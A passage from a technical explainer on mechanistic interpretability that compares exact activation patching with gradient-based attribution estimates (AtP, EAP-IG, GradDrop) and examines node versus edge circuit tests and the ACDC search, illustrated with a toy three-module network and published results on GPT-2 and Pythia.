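This share depends on how we measure direct effects. Rushing and Nanda hold the scale fixed, but an exact patch of the edge to the output would also give 0.21 in the example, so the direct and total effects would agree. The share also depends on the score, because a 2% rescaling changes a logit of 15 by 0.3 but a logit difference of 3.56 by only 0.07.

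The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda identify is in the MLPs, where a small set of neurons normally erases part of what earlier modules have written, but erases less when the head is removed. McGrath and colleagues had already seen this MLP response, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single, simple explanation.

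### Zero ablation and "direct effects" in a jet classifier

Researchers have also looked for these disagreements outside language models. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studies a transformer with 1.3 million parameters that classifies jets as coming from either a top quark or a lighter quark or gluon. Jets are sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions.

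Rai and Ganguly first set each of the model's 16 main attention heads to zero. The two most important were L0H1 (layer 0, head 1) and L1H3. Zeroing L0H1 lowered the score on top-quark jets by 1.49, and zeroing L1H3 lowered it by 1.47. But their "direct effects" were 4.25 for L0H1 and −2.48 for L1H3, so two heads with nearly equal total effects appear at first to have direct effects of opposite sign.

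The second pair of numbers doesn't measure direct effects in Pearl's sense. Rai and Ganguly write a head's clean output into the corrupted run and let all other components process the corrupted input. They don't describe holding the later heads fixed, so the procedure appears to be a node patch in the restoring direction, which measures a total effect.

They also divide each result by the difference between the average clean and corrupted scores, which is only −0.068. The 4.25 therefore corresponds to a change of −0.29 in the score, and the −2.48 to a change of +0.17. Both are small compared with the drop of about 1.5 from setting either head to zero. The study shows that removing a head and restoring it can rank heads very differently, but this isn't evidence that direct and total effects disagree.

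Rai and Ganguly's evidence for compensation is weak too. When they set two heads in the same layer to zero, the damage was much less than the sum of the damage from zeroing each one alone. They take this as a sign of redundancy, but redundancy should make the joint damage larger than the sum.

The figures look suspicious. Judging by the sums in the paper, removing L1H0 alone does about 0.74 of damage and removing L1H3 alone does about 1.50, yet removing both does only 0.738. In all four same-layer pairs, the damage from removing both heads almost exactly matches the smaller of the two individual amounts. We would see this if the program had switched off only one head in each pair.

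### Is the compensation an artefact of patching?

Lieberum and colleagues worried that backup behaviour might be an artefact. In ordinary use, no head's output disappears while everything before it stays the same, so a network's response to such a change may reveal little about how it normally works. McGrath and colleagues were similarly puzzled that the Hydra effect protects a model from damage it never suffers in use. They conjectured that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would make robustness useful during training.

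The replacement value affects how much compensation we see. Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Pythia-160M and checked how often the final scale shrank on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. It shrank on 100% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, 98.75% with averages and 90.66% with outputs from other text. For another head, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

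But compensation also occurs when the head's output is replaced with something other than zeros. Wang and colleagues used averages, and both McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda used outputs from other text. This only partly answers the objection, because an output from another text is a natural value for the head but doesn't fit the rest of the current text. The resulting residual stream may still be one that no input would produce.

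Ahmad and colleagues tested the objection more directly by gradually changing a module's output between two values it actually takes. The two versions of module C from earlier show why this helps. One always subtracts half of what it reads. The other writes nothing until $a + b$ falls below 5, and then makes up the difference. Setting B to 0 raises C's output in both cases, by 2 and by 3, so we can't tell from this whether C was already opposing B or switched on in response. We can tell by lowering B's output from 4 to 3, which raises the first C's output by 0.5 and leaves the second's at 0.

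Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and every true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the values of these core neurons on a "dose" scale, where +1 is the neuron's clean value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint.

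Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a statement (a dose of 1) and 2 on its partner (a dose of −1). An activation of 4 is then a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, well outside the range between the two natural values. Setting it to its average over a dataset can be almost any dose, depending on the prompt.

At each dose, they measured how much later neurons and other small units contributed to the verdict. Between −1 and +1, the contribution of a unit $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

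$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose, $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core neurons, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part of its contribution that doesn't depend on them. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit opposes the core signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They fitted the lines at three doses, then predicted the contributions at two new doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

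This suggests that the counterweights already oppose the core neurons in the clean run and that removing the core signal reduces this opposition, rather than the counterweights becoming active only after the patch. On this account, a small total effect reflects how the intact network responds to natural changes in the signal and isn't produced by the patch. The models' weights support this interpretation, because units whose input weights more closely matched what a core neuron writes tended to have steeper lines, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

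Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found. This may be because Ahmad and colleagues measure the difference between the logits of right and wrong answer words, which rescaling affects less than it affects a single large logit.

Ahmad and colleagues claim to have found the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely, but their evidence is narrower than this claim. They picked later units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights among those units is little evidence about the rest of the network. The main experiment covers one task. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight line, all as counterweights, and the other three remain unexplained. The response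 also levels off at doses beyond −1 instead of following the straight line, and zeroing a neuron can produce a dose in that range.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests at least two kinds of compensation. In Pythia-410M, the study removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, one at a time. As it removed more of them, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression fell almost to zero.

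The study also compared removing the retrieval heads completely with cutting only their direct edges into selected later heads. Complete removal made the backup heads contribute more on average, while cutting the direct edges left their contribution unchanged or slightly lower, so losing direct input can't explain the backup response on its own. Cutting only the direct edges did change the contribution of the copy-suppression heads, as we would expect of heads that counteract their input. Testing only the edges from retrieval heads to backup heads would have missed the backup response.

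## What do gradient estimates of node and edge effects compute?

Gradient methods estimate the effect of a patch without running the patched network. They measure the slope of the score with respect to an activation at its clean value, and assume that the slope stays the same up to the corrupted value. Nanda introduced this technique in *Attribution Patching*, and Syed and colleagues applied it to every edge in the graph.

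### From a patch to a slope

Let $L$ be the score, such as the logit difference. If a module's output changes slightly, $L$ changes by roughly the dot product of that change with the gradient of $L$. Applying this to the whole step from the clean to the corrupted value gives a first-order Taylor estimate:

$$L_{\text{patched}} \approx L_{\text{clean}} + (\text{out}_s^{\text{corrupted}} - \text{out}_s^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{\text{out}_s} L$$

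Subtracting the patched score from the clean one gives the node's attribution score:

$$\hat E(s) = \Delta_s \cdot \nabla_{\text{out}_s} L, \qquad \Delta_s = \text{out}_s^{\text{clean}} - \text{out}_s^{\text{corrupted}}$$

The score of an edge uses the same change in the sender's output, but takes the gradient at the receiver's input:

$$\hat E(s \to r) = \Delta_s \cdot \nabla_{\text{input}_r} L$$

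Both gradients come from the clean run. The gradient at the sender's output covers every route from the sender to the score, while the gradient at the receiver's input covers only the routes that start at that receiver. Syed and colleagues explain that the receiver's input is the right place to take an edge's gradient because that input is the sum of all the incoming edges. A small change in one edge changes the sum by the same amount, so the two have the same gradient.

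These estimates are exact in the linear three-module network but inaccurate in the nonlinear version, where C writes a nonzero value only when $a + b$ is below 5. C's clean input is 6, so it would still write 0 if that input changed slightly, and the gradient at C's input is 0. Raising B's input by one unit raises both $b$ and the output by 2, so the gradient at B's input is 2.

| | Change in $a$ | Gradient | Attribution score | Exact effect |
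|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→output | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A→B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A→C | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Node A | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The node's score is six times its exact effect because the slope in the clean run does not include C's compensation. A gradient does include the effect of a module that already counteracts A in the clean run, as C does in the linear network, but not the effect of a backup that becomes active only when the damage is large enough.

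Edges to the final output are the easiest to estimate, because each edge's attribution score equals its sender's direct effect if we hold the scale of the last normalisation fixed.

### Why two forward passes and one backward pass are enough

The corrupted run provides every sender's corrupted output, and the clean run provides every clean output. A backward pass then works from the score towards the input, computing the score's gradient at each point. Training uses these gradients to adjust the network's weights, while attribution patching saves the gradients with respect to the activations.

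Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that one factor in the edge formula depends only on the sender and the other only on the receiver. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiver inputs, counting queries, keys and values separately. At each token, 157 sender changes and 445 receiver gradients are therefore enough to score all 32,491 edges.

Each edge still needs its own dot product. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 entries, the dot products take about 25 million multiplications per token, compared with about 85 million in the layers during one forward pass. The computation for the dot products grows with the square of the number of modules. For Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues calculate that the dot products take more computation than finding the two factors.

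Nanda considers patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads separately at every token of a 100-token prompt. Exact patching would need 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

### Signed edge scores add up to the node score

Imagine that each of a sender's $n$ receivers reads its own copy of the sender's output, and write the score as a function of the copies, $F(v_1, \dots, v_n)$. An edge patch changes one copy and a node patch changes them all. In the clean run, every copy has the same value $v$, so by the chain rule

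$$\nabla_v F(v, \dots, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{v_i} F = \sum_r \nabla_{\text{input}_r} L$$

The second step uses the fact that each receiver's input is a plain sum. Taking the dot product of both sides with $\Delta_s$ gives

$$\hat E(s) = \sum_r \hat E(s \to r)$$

This holds however nonlinear the network is, as long as the set of edges is complete and all the gradients come from the same run. In the example, $2 + 4 + 0 = 6$. Kramár and colleagues split the gradient further, into one term for each path from the node to the output. The direct path from A scores 2, the path through B alone scores 4, and the paths through C alone and through B then C each score 0.

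Exact effects don't obey this identity. They differ by the interaction between the edges, which was −1 in the example. The error in a node's score is therefore

$$\hat E(s) - E(s) = \sum_r \left[\hat E(s \to r) - E(s \to r)\right] - I$$

where $I$ is the interaction. The errors for the edges are 0, 3 and 1, so the error for the node is $4 + 1 = 5$.

A node's score can be wrong even when all its edges' scores are right. Nanda's original version works in the restoring direction, so it takes the gradients from the corrupted run. There, $a$ and $b$ are 0 and C writes 5, so C's output falls by one unit for each unit added to its input. The gradients are 1 at the output, 0 at B and −1 at C, which gives edge scores of 2, 0 and −2. Each score equals the gain from restoring that edge alone. The node's score is their sum, 0, but restoring the whole node gains 1.

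The identity holds only for the edges out of one module. Two similar sums give wrong totals. The first adds node scores across layers. Nanda notes that the scores of all the heads in a layer add up to the score of that attention layer, but that we can't add the score of a head in layer 7 to that of a head in layer 8. In our network, A scores 6 and B scores 4. Both scores include the 4 that A contributes through B, so the estimate for patching A and B together is 6 rather than 10.

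The scores of the edges into a module also need not sum to the module's own score. C's two incoming edges both score 0 because the gradient at C's input is zero. But C writes 0 in the clean run and 5 in the corrupted run, so C itself scores −5. A researcher who keeps only the edges with large scores would keep the edge out of C and drop both edges into it. This also happens in practice. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, scored the edges of GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, and the top edges included many from heads with no selected incoming edges.

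### What absolute values and sums over positions lose

Syed and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, which makes sense for finding edges that either help or hurt. Summing absolute values to score a node is riskier. In the earlier network where C writes $-(a + b)$, A's edges to the output, B and C score 2, 0 and −2, and their signed sum of 0 is exactly node A's effect. The sum of their absolute values is 4, which is only an upper bound on the size of the node's score and doesn't estimate the effect of any patch.

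The absolute sum is also biased towards modules with many receivers. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, while one in the tenth has 76. If every edge had a meaningless score of 0.001 or −0.001, the absolute sums would be 0.409 and 0.076, and the early head would look about five times as important. If the signs were random, most of these scores would cancel in a signed sum.

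The sign of an edge's score also helps show what the edge does. On the indirect object task, Syed and colleagues grouped edges by the role of their sender. Measured as clean minus patched, the average score was 0.09 for edges out of the name mover heads and −0.31 for edges out of the negative name movers. This fits the heads' roles in the circuit, and taking absolute values would hide the difference in sign.

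Kramár and colleagues instead take absolute values before averaging over prompts. A node that raises the score on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half then still gets a high attribution, even though its average effect is zero. The result therefore measures the typical size of a node's effect, in either direction, rather than its average effect.

The same choice comes up when we combine token positions. Written out, the score of an edge is

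$$\hat E(s \to r) = \sum_t \Delta_{s,t} \cdot \nabla_{\text{input}_{r,t}} L$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens. The signed sum is the right first-order estimate for a patch that covers every position at once. But suppose an edge scores 1.5 at the second "John" and −1.5 at "to". The total is 0, so a ranking would put this edge with the edges that do nothing, even though it matters at two positions. Summing absolute values gives 3, but this could equally come from an edge that adds 1.5 at both.

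Position-aware edge attribution patching, a 2025 variant, scores each position separately. This needs no extra passes for an edge that stays at one token, because the program already computes a dot product at each position before summing the results.

### Averaging the gradient between the two inputs

When a function is flat around an activation's current value, the gradient is zero and so is the estimate, even if a larger change to the activation would change the function's output a lot. This happens to C's input in the clean run. The choice of score can also make every gradient zero. The KL divergence between the clean and patched output distributions has its minimum, 0, in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero and so is every attribution score. Syed and colleagues avoid this problem by using scores such as the logit difference.

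Hanna and colleagues instead take gradients at several points between the two inputs, an idea that they borrow from integrated gradients, a method for scoring a network's input features. They blend the token embeddings of the clean sentence, $z$, with those of the corrupted sentence, $z'$, and average the gradients:

$$\hat E_{\text{IG}}(s \to r) = \Delta_s \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\text{input}_r} L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

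Hanna and colleagues call this EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. With $m = 1$ it is ordinary edge attribution patching. They use five steps, which takes about five times as long as one. The KL divergence also has nonzero gradients at the blended inputs, so EAP-IG works with that score.

In our network, the five steps use inputs of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. C is active for the first four, so the average gradient is −0.8 at C's input and 0.4 at B's. The estimates for A's edges are now 2, 0.8 and −1.6, against exact effects of 2, 1 and −1. The estimate for the node is 1.2, against an exact effect of 1. With many more steps, the edge estimates approach 2, 0.67 and −1.67, and the node estimate approaches 1.

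Adding steps doesn't make the edge scores converge to the exact effects, because a blended input changes every module at once, while an edge patch corrupts one connection and leaves everything else clean. The estimate for node A is correct only because the whole input passes through A. For node B, the estimate with many steps is 0.67, but the exact effect is 1. They differ because the blended inputs also change what A sends to C.

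Hanna and colleagues compare their method with a related one by Marks and colleagues, which blends a module's output rather than the input. To score B, we hold $a$ at 2 and move $b$ from 0 to 4. C is active for the first three quarters of the way, while $b$ is below 3, so B→C scores −3 and node B scores 1, and both scores are exact. With enough steps, a node's score under this method always equals its exact effect, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. The edge scores divide that effect among the edges, so they needn't equal the effects of patching the edges one at a time.

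The drawback is that each layer of heads or MLP needs its own set of passes, so the compute required grows with the depth of the network. If we blended A's and B's outputs in the same pass, the change in A would again affect B's score. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, this method found circuits about as good as those from EAP-IG, which takes less compute.

### Saturated attention and routes that cancel

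Kramár and colleagues studied when attribution patching gives a low score to a node with a large effect. These false negatives are more harmful than false positives, because a researcher can run exact patches on the highest-scoring nodes and discard those that don't matter, but will never check a node that scores near zero.

Saturated attention is one cause of error in gradient estimates. If we change the key at a single token and hold everything else fixed, the attention to that token is an S-shaped function of the match between query and key, nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 99.8% of its attention, where the slope is only 0.25 percentage points per unit of match. If a patch lowers the match by 8 units, the gradient estimate is a drop of 2 percentage points, but attention actually drops by 88 points, to about 12%.

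Kramár and colleagues compute this step exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For a query, they combine its corrupted value with the clean keys, work out the new attention weights, and estimate the effect as

$$\hat E(q) = \left(\text{attn}^{\text{clean}} - \text{attn}^{\text{patched}}\right) \cdot \nabla_{\text{attn}} L$$

Keys need a similar correction. Correcting all the queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country a city is in, the correction greatly reduced false negatives among queries and keys.

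The other cause is cancellation between a node's direct and indirect effects. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. A 10% error in the indirect effect, making it −4.95, lowers the estimated total to 0.05, a tenth of its true value.

To break up the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the stream, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. In the version of our network where C writes $-(a + b)$, node A scores 0 without GradDrop. Blocking C leaves the direct path and the path through B, which give a score of $2 + 4 = 6$. Blocking B gives 0, and so does blocking A. GradDrop divides the total by the number of layers minus one, so A's new score is $6/2 = 3$.

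That example also shows a drawback of GradDrop. Patching node A has an exact effect of 0, so GradDrop replaces a correct score with a wrong one. It flags nodes whose routes have opposing effects, whether the cancellation is real or comes from estimation error, and an exact patch is needed to tell which. GradDrop also makes the backward computation grow with the depth of the network.

Kramár and colleagues give some evidence that cancellation causes errors in practice. They highlight three neurons in Pythia-12B with large effects that ordinary attribution patching ranked far too low and GradDrop ranked much better. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain its low score, although effects along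 two indirect routes could have cancelled each other.

The method with both changes is called AtP\*. For edges, Kramár and colleagues recommend leaving out GradDrop, because a node's opposing routes already appear as separate edges with opposite signs. They keep the attention correction and add a similar one for MLPs, which estimates the input to each neuron linearly but recomputes the neuron's response. The attention correction adds relatively more computation for edges than for nodes, since every sender changes a query or key differently. For a 14-token sentence, it multiplies the dot-product computation for edges into queries and keys by about 7.5. Kramár and colleagues calculated how much computation the edge method requires, but tested accuracy only for nodes.

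### Normalisation

Layer normalisation can make gradient estimates badly wrong for large patches, though they are accurate for small ones. Lengthening the residual stream vector doesn't change the normalised vector, so the gradient estimate is zero for any change that points along the stream.

In the simplified normalisation from earlier, the stream is (6, 8), and the network divides it by its length, 10, and outputs the first entry, 0.6. The gradient at the stream is (0.064, −0.048). If we corrupt A→output, the stream becomes (4, 8). The attribution score is $2 \times 0.064 = 0.128$, and the exact effect is 0.153. If we instead replace the whole stream with (8, −6), a perpendicular vector of the same length, the output rises to 0.8. The exact effect is then −0.2, but the attribution score is −0.8.

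Nanda suggests treating the normalisation scale as a constant in the backward pass. This gives the exact effect, −0.2, in the second case, but in the first it gives 0.2, which is further from 0.153 than the ordinary score. Kramár and colleagues also conclude, from a geometric analysis, that fixing the scale helps when the corrupted vector has a similar length to the clean one but a very different direction, and mostly hurts when the two are close. It therefore suits patches to the whole residual stream better than patches to single heads or edges.

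Relevance patching, a method from 2025, changes the backward pass more broadly. It replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that traces a network's output back through its layers using a fixed rule for each type of operation. It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

### Adding a second-order term

We can also keep the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the slope changes:

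$$E(s) \approx \Delta_s \cdot \nabla_{\text{out}_s} L - \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta_s^\top H_s\, \Delta_s$$

where $H_s$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to the sender's output. This matters more for nodes than for edges. A node's second-order term includes a contribution from every pair of its outgoing edges, and these are the interactions that first-order scores leave out. An edge's own term includes only the curvature along that edge.

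Suppose A's output reaches a module D along two edges that deliver $u = 2$ and $v = 2$, and D outputs $uv = 4$. Corrupting an edge sets its value to 0. The gradient along each edge is 2, so each edge's estimated effect is $2 \times 2 = 4$, which is exact. The node's estimated effect is $4 + 4 = 8$, but its exact effect is 4, because corrupting both inputs lowers the product from 4 to 0, just as corrupting either one does. Adding the node's second-order term, −4, gives the exact effect. Attention heads contain products like this because they multiply attention weights by values.

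The correction can't help with the module that tops up the sum to 5. C's response has a sharp corner, and the clean run lies on the flat part beyond it, where the second derivative is also 0, so the node's estimate stays at 6. A saturated attention weight poses a similar problem because the shape of the curve near its end reveals little about the steep part further along. Second-order terms also take more computation, because they require multiplying each $\Delta_s$ by its own second-derivative matrix, and a single backward pass doesn't provide these products.

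### How close are the scores to exact patching?

Nanda compared attribution scores with exact patches for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The two matched well for head outputs, for queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of most layers. They matched poorly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. The mismatch in the residual stream is partly due to normalisation, as in the example above. For the first MLP, Nanda suggests that it acts as an extension of the token embeddings. A point halfway between two embeddings doesn't correspond to any word, so there is little reason to expect the score to change steadily between them.

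Syed and colleagues plotted the exact effect of each edge against its attribution score on the Docstring task, in which a four-layer attention-only model completes the documentation of a Python function. The best-fitting line explained only 27% of the variance and had a slope of 0.53. They conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

I don't think the slope of 0.53 shows that the scores are generally twice too large. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and the slope of the fitted line equals the correlation times the ratio of the exact effects' spread to the scores' spread. That ratio is $0.53 / 0.52 \approx 1.02$, so the exact effects vary about as much as the scores. With nearly equal spreads, the weak correlation alone produces a slope near one half. The weak correlation also means that the scores are unreliable for individual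 edges.

Some edges get scores that are far too large. Syed and colleagues examined three of the worst, all running from the embeddings to a head's key input. As they moved each edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose quickly at first and then levelled off or came back down, so the initial slope greatly overestimated the final change. Like Nanda, they suspect that blends of embeddings are abnormal inputs for the network.

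On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with exact edge effects, and that ordinary edge attribution scores always correlated less. But EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller, and the difference between the two methods' errors was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG also ranked the full set of edges less accurately. It can correlate better but rank worse because a few edges with large effects dominate the correlation, while the ranking gives equal weight to thousands of edges that barely matter. Among roughly the top 50 edges, EAP-IG agreed with exact patching better than ordinary edge attribution did.

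Kramár and colleagues ran the largest test on nodes, using Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the nodes with the largest exact effects and confirm them by patching. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of nodes, and AtP\* missed even fewer important nodes. It did notably worse on the indirect object task when they restored clean values instead of corrupting them, and they couldn't explain why. The test measures only whether a method ranks the important nodes near the top, so a method could pass even if its estimates were wrong by a factor of two.

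After confirming the nodes with the highest scores, a researcher can check the remaining nodes by patching random subsets of them and comparing the effects of subsets with and without each node. This gives a statistical upper limit on how large an effect the scores could have missed.

None of these studies compares node and edge estimates on the same model and task. Nanda's good results are for heads in GPT-2 small, while Syed and colleagues' poor ones are for edges in a much smaller model on a different task, so the difference in accuracy may have nothing to do with nodes and edges. The formula for the node's error suggests that node estimates should often be worse, since a node's error is the sum of its edges' errors plus the interaction between them. But errors with opposite signs can cancel in the sum, and the error for an edge with a small effect can be large relative to that effect.

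## Should a circuit be found and tested by its nodes or by its edges?

The claim that a circuit consists of particular edges needs an edge test. A node test leaves every connection between the circuit's modules intact, including those the researcher left out, so it can't show whether the choice of edges was right. A node test is enough for the weaker claim that certain modules matter. The choice also affects the search for a circuit, because we can't tell from a list of important modules which of them pass information to which.

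### From scores to a circuit

Once every node or edge has a score, from exact patches or from gradients, the simplest way to build a circuit is to keep the highest-scoring ones, down to some threshold or up to some number. To test the result, we overwrite everything outside it with corrupted or average values and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues reported this as a percentage of the full model's logit difference:

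$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full model}}} \times 100$$

Miller and colleagues describe three more tests. Corrupting the circuit in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, restoring the circuit in a corrupted run should bring it back, and restoring everything else in a corrupted run should not. Restoring the circuit can give a different result from corrupting everything outside it. If we restore nodes, their clean outputs also reach later modules along edges that the circuit omits. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

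### What a node test leaves open

In the linear three-module network, the output is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Suppose a researcher claims that A affects the output only through B. The circuit then has four edges: A→B, B→C, B→output and C→output.

Only the edge test shows that the claim is wrong. All three modules belong to this circuit, so a node test has nothing to overwrite, the output stays at 3, and the circuit scores 100%. The edge test cuts A→output and A→C. B still reads 2 and writes 4, but C reads only B's 4 and writes −2, so the output is $0 + 4 - 2 = 2$ and the circuit scores 67%.

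Now suppose the researcher leaves out only A→C. The node test again gives 100%. In the edge test, C writes −2 instead of −3, so the output is $2 + 4 - 2 = 4$ and the score is 133%. The circuit scores higher than the full network because it lacks an edge that lowers the output. A score above 100% is as much a mismatch with the full network as a score below 100%.

If both tests use the same replacement values, the edge test makes every cut that the node test makes, and also cuts the unlisted edges that start at the circuit's modules. The difference between the two results is the joint effect of those extra edges. The edge test gives the lower score if they help the behaviour on balance, and the higher score if they hurt it.

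### How ACDC chooses edges

ACDC builds and tests a circuit at the same time. Conmy and colleagues start with the full graph and proceed as follows:

1. Take the receivers in order, from the final output back towards the input.
2. For each receiver, take its incoming edges one at a time, starting with the latest sender.
3. Corrupt that edge along with all the edges already removed, and measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the result.
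4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

In symbols, ACDC removes an edge $e$ from the current circuit $H$ if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{e\}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model and the divergence is an average over prompts. Each decision therefore depends on the earlier ones, whereas a ranking of separately scored edges ignores what else the circuit lacks.

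We can run the search on the three-module network. Its output is a single number, so we replace the KL divergence with the distance from the clean output of 3, and set $\tau = 1.5$.

| Edge tested | $y$ with the edge cut | Distance from 3 | Rise in distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C→output | 6 | 3 | 3 | Keep |
| B→output | −1 | 4 | 4 | Keep |
| A→output | 1 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| B→C | 5 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
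| A→C | 4 | 1 | 1 | Remove |
| A→B | 2 | 1 | 0 | Remove |

On its own, A→B has an effect of 2, larger than the threshold. But removing A→C has already left the output 1 too high, and removing A→B then leaves it 1 too low. The output is equally far from the correct value either way, so the search treats A→B as useless.

ACDC never retests edges it has already checked, so the final circuit still contains B→output, B→C and C→output. These edges now carry only zeros, because B no longer receives anything from the clean input. Removing them would leave the circuit's output at 2. With a threshold of 0.5, ACDC would have kept all six edges.

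A real model has thousands of edges, so a single decision rarely matters this much, but Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC was sensitive to its settings. On one task, changing the order it tested the senders in changed the result. The choice of score also mattered. With the logit difference on the indirect object task, ACDC missed the negative name mover heads, which push the model towards the wrong name. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

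Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC by comparing its circuits with ones that researchers had worked out by hand or that were known from a model's construction. In the example they show for the indirect object task, every head that ACDC kept belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. ACDC also separated circuit edges from other edges better than two other methods did on three of the five tasks. But the comparison depends on how accurate the hand-made circuits are. The indirect object circuit has 1,041 edges in this graph, and Conmy and colleagues expect such circuits to include some edges that don't matter and miss some that do.

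They therefore also measured how closely each circuit matched the full model for its size, on the task of continuing a repeated pattern. Above 20 edges, ACDC did slightly better than the other two methods. As a further check, they ran all three methods on networks with reset weights, where there should be no circuit to find. The other two methods were somewhat more likely than ACDC to find one anyway.

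### Joining the important nodes

The two methods compared with ACDC both score nodes. Subnetwork Probing learns a mask that removes as many modules as possible while keeping the predictions similar, and Head Importance Score for Pruning ranks modules by a gradient-based score. For the comparison, Conmy and colleagues turned each set of modules into a set of edges by including every edge between two sufficiently important modules.

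Miller and colleagues object that this can make it impossible to rank the edges correctly, because two modules may both matter while the edge between them does nothing. Suppose module P writes 3 to the final output, and a later module Q writes 2 based only on the token embeddings. Patching P has an effect of 3 and patching Q has an effect of 2. Patching the edge P→Q has no effect, because Q does not use what P writes. Joining the important nodes would still add this edge to the circuit.

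In the indirect object circuit, the four S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the three name movers, which write to the logits. These connections make 15 edges, with 12 between heads and three to the output. If we instead include every possible edge among the seven heads and the output, counting query, key and value inputs separately, we get 61 edges, with 54 between heads in different layers and seven to the output. The extra 46 include direct edges from the S-inhibition heads to the logits, although these heads work mainly through the name movers.

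A node ranking can find the right modules without showing how they are connected. *Beyond Patching* ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices by patterns in the gradients across paraphrases, without any corrupted prompts. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belong to the known circuit. This is good evidence about which heads matter, but it doesn't show whether a given S-inhibition head acts on a given name mover.

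Miller and colleagues tested edge versions of all three methods on the compiled transformer that tracks the proportion of x's and on another that reverses a sequence. In Conmy and colleagues' experiments, ACDC had done poorly on both when it patched in values from another input, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros.

Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the circuits used as the correct answers, which included edges that matter only if the replacement value is zero, such as the token-position edge described earlier. They redefined the correct circuit as the edges that matter when the replacement comes from another input, and changed the two node methods to score edges. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

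The result shows that the search and the answer key have to use the same kind of replacement. It is weaker evidence about large models, because the first of these transformers has only four active parts: the input, one MLP, one head and the output.

### Testing published circuits both ways

Wang and colleagues described the indirect object circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by nodes. They replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, and did the same for the circuit's heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. The circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference.

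Miller and colleagues repeated the test with edges and got substantially higher scores. When they limited the edge test to the circuit's token positions, the median score was well above 100%. They find this concerning because this version of the test best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed. By the reasoning above, the edges that the circuit omits between its heads must, on balance, lower the logit difference. A node test can't detect this because it leaves those edges in place.

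Other choices also changed the score:

- Values from a single corrupted sentence gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for the node test.
- Corrupting every token position outside the circuit's modules or edges, without regard to the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
- Averaging over more sentences raised it.
- Sentences that introduced the repeated name first scored higher than those that introduced the other name first.

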